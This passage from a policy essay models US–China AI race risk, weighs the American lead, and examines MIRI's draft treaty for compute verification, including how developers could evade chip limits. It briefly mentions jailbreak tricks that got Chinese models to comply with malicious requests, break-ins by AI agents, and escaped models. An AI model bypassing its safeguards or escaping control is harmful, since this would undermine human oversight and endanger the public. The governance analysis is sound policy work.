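Suppose the teams can see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. The rival prefers this to losing whenever:

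s − Δ > s × (1 − e)

To prevent it, the leader can't choose a safety level higher than Δ/e. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Closer competition therefore raises the danger. Adding teams can raise it too, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between them is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. At full enmity, the average risk rises from 67 to 83 percent.

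The teams are safer if they know less about capabilities. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the risk at full enmity is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A leader that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to cut its safety work. Publishing capability scores could therefore make a race more dangerous, though evaluators could still check each company's safety work without revealing its capabilities to rivals.

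These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner and makes disaster certain for a team that does no safety work. It also assumes that teams know how risky their systems are, whereas overconfident developers underestimate the risk.

In the model, the danger grows as rivals become more afraid of losing. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* quotes Bessent saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". That view corresponds to an enmity of about 1, the most dangerous value in the model. An agreement that made losing less frightening, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI, could lower the risk even if it didn't limit anyone's research. With a lead of 0.3, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the modeled risk from 70 to 40 percent.

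### How large is the American lead?

By most estimates, Chinese developers are several months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself put the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

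Other comparisons make the race look closer. *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) relays Stanford University's finding of a 2.7 percent performance gap between the two countries' best models, though even a small gap can take months to close. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares American models with Kimi K3, using results that its Chinese developer, Moonshot, published in July. Of 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

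Chinese executives sometimes play down their position. In January, officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up and blamed American chip controls, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). One analyst suspected they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips.

All these comparisons use models that developers have released or described. Companies on both sides can hold models back, so the actual lead may be larger or smaller.

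A seven-month lead leaves room for some restraint. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week delay and no Chinese company slowed down, the delay would use up about a fifth of the lead. If a 75-day waiting period added 15 days to each generation, it would take about 14 generations to use up the lead. A one-year halt would be too long because it would exceed the lead.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, a longer pause would require the rest of the world to join.

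### Would a slowdown in America slow China too?

The six-month estimate may be too pessimistic, because some Chinese progress depends on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed, Chinese companies would have less advanced methods to steal and weaker models to use for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Some evidence points to large-scale copying. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Bessent told Congress that distillation is "a polite scientific word for steal". If he is right, China's dependence on American models weakens his case against pausing, because a developer that relies on copying can keep up much more easily than it can pull ahead.

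But an American slowdown would affect a company seven months behind mainly as it caught up, because it would still have seven months of American advances to copy. If half of its progress came from copying, it would continue at about half speed once it had nothing left to copy. Nobody knows the actual share, and the number of tokens a company extracted doesn't show how much those tokens improved its models.

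China also depends on foreign chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, describes Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leaders. Chinese developers therefore still train most of their frontier models on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. This gives the United States some influence over the pace of Chinese development, but that influence will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

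### Could a lost lead be permanent?

In his warning, Bessent assumes that America couldn't recover if China pulled ahead. This is plausible if AI does a growing share of AI research, because whoever has the best model may then also improve fastest. If a leader advanced twice as fast as its follower, a gap equal to six months of the follower's work would double in six months. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that this kind of acceleration may already be widening America's lead.

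American developers that fell behind could copy Chinese ones in turn, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and study them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But the Chinese government could end this copying by restricting exports of the country's best models, a step it was reportedly considering in 2026.

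The fear of losing a lead permanently is a good reason to avoid a long one-sided halt just as AI is about to take over AI research, but that is roughly when Bostrom would pause. The same fear is a much weaker objection to short delays while the lead is several months. So a domestic law could require the short delays immediately and require longer halts only if China accepts the same limits.

### "We are the safer developer"

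The second premise is hard to believe when every competitor makes the same claim. As with the unilateralist's curse, the company most likely to press ahead may be the one that most overrates its own safety.

The case for restraint is stronger when a developer doubts that it is safer than its rival. In the two-developer example, suppose A can't tell which of them has the 10 percent risk and which has the 20 percent risk. If A is equally likely to be either, its best estimate of each developer's risk is 15 percent. The total risk is then 15 percent whoever is first, so A wouldn't raise it by stopping. If A instead halved its own risk while its chance of being first fell to 60 percent, the total would fall to 10.5 percent.

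Amodei offers some evidence that Anthropic's example makes the industry safer. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says that job candidates have chosen Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that other companies have then become more interested in those practices. Outsiders would learn more from the results of identical tests on every company's models, safeguards and security.

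Amodei also admits that staying ahead accelerates the whole field, so a company can be safer than its rivals and still raise the total risk. With both A and B in the race, the total risk was 12 percent. If B would have taken years longer without A's example and used that time to cut its own risk from 20 to 9 percent, the world would have been safer without A.

The claim is easier to test between countries. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but the difference is large enough to be fairly good evidence that Chinese models have been easier to misuse.

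The evidence on loss of control is much weaker. The best-documented break-ins by AI agents in 2026 involved American companies' models, perhaps because those models are more capable or because American companies disclose more. In any case, a more capable model with better safeguards isn't necessarily less likely to escape.

### How to check that rivals comply

A domestic rule is the easiest to enforce, because the government already has authority over the companies and their data centres. The government could make companies report large data centres and purchases of advanced chips, send inspectors to check training records against the companies' declarations, and fine violators or stop them from selling the resulting model. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could start regulating the pace of its own companies' AI development with almost no further preparation. Amodei considers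 embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

The less likely violators are to be caught, the larger the penalties have to be. If breaking the rule is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors catch one violator in five, the fine must exceed $50 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Stopping the company from using or selling the model could be more effective, since that removes much of the gain.

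Rival governments can't rely on each other's courts or inspectors. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore let the United States and China each gather its own evidence that the other was complying, under an executive council that the two countries would initially run together. The checks would begin with chips, because developers need thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues describe three main tasks:

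- Find existing chips, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
- Track new chips from the few companies able to make them.
- Put every group of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a monitored facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing.

The 16-chip limit looks severe, since 16 H100s cost only about $500,000 in 2025. But if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the draft's monitoring level of 10²² operations in about 18 days and its limit of 10²⁴ operations in about five years.

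Inspectors would initially need continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition's countries would also develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips, which could reduce the number of inspections. Violators would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project directly.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up America's lead and some of AI's benefits, and would risk exposing sensitive information to foreign inspectors. They also say governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it. A government that expected AI to bring permanent dominance might ignore any sanction, so the inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for other countries to stop it.

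### How a developer could cheat

The computing limits become less effective as training requires less computation. By the draft's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, only four times the banned level. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match that model within the limit about 15 months later.

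The countries could respond by lowering the thresholds. The draft's restrictions on research into better training methods would be much harder to check than its limits on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers can work out a new method, so inspectors would have to rely heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

A developer could also spread its chips across many buildings. A hundred hidden groups of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million in chips and could reach 10²⁴ operations in about five weeks, even if slow connections between them halved their speed. Training across distant sites already works on a smaller scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used groups of eight H100s on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. That took about 6 × 10²² operations, above the draft's monitoring level but below its ban. Chip tracking would make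 it harder to assemble 1,600 chips in secret, but it would have to cover small purchases too.

Secret internal use would be harder to see from outside. A data centre serving millions of customers and one running thousands of AI researchers can use similar chips and amounts of electricity. Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to distinguish training from ordinary use, because much of it consists of running the model and scoring its answers. An embedded evaluator would be much more likely to notice secret use than an inspector counting chips.

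Finally, a company could move restricted work to a country without the rule, as Chinese developers already do to use foreign chips. The US Commerce Department has restricted access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A domestic safety rule could similarly cover a company's work anywhere in the world and any model sold in the country. That would stop an American company from avoiding the rule by renting computers abroad, but it would have little effect on a foreign company that didn't need American customers or chips.

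### The US–China talks

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks but haven't agreed to any limit on AI development. In May 2026, Bessent said the talks were possible only because America was ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). If he is right, American negotiators have a reason to seek an agreement before the lead disappears.

In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. On November 10, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

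When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Disputes over AI chips continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

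The dialogue may have stalled. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, said both sides had confirmed a round for November 27. But in December The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

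The incident channel could still be useful without a wider agreement, since either government could warn the other about an escaped model without revealing its best methods. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
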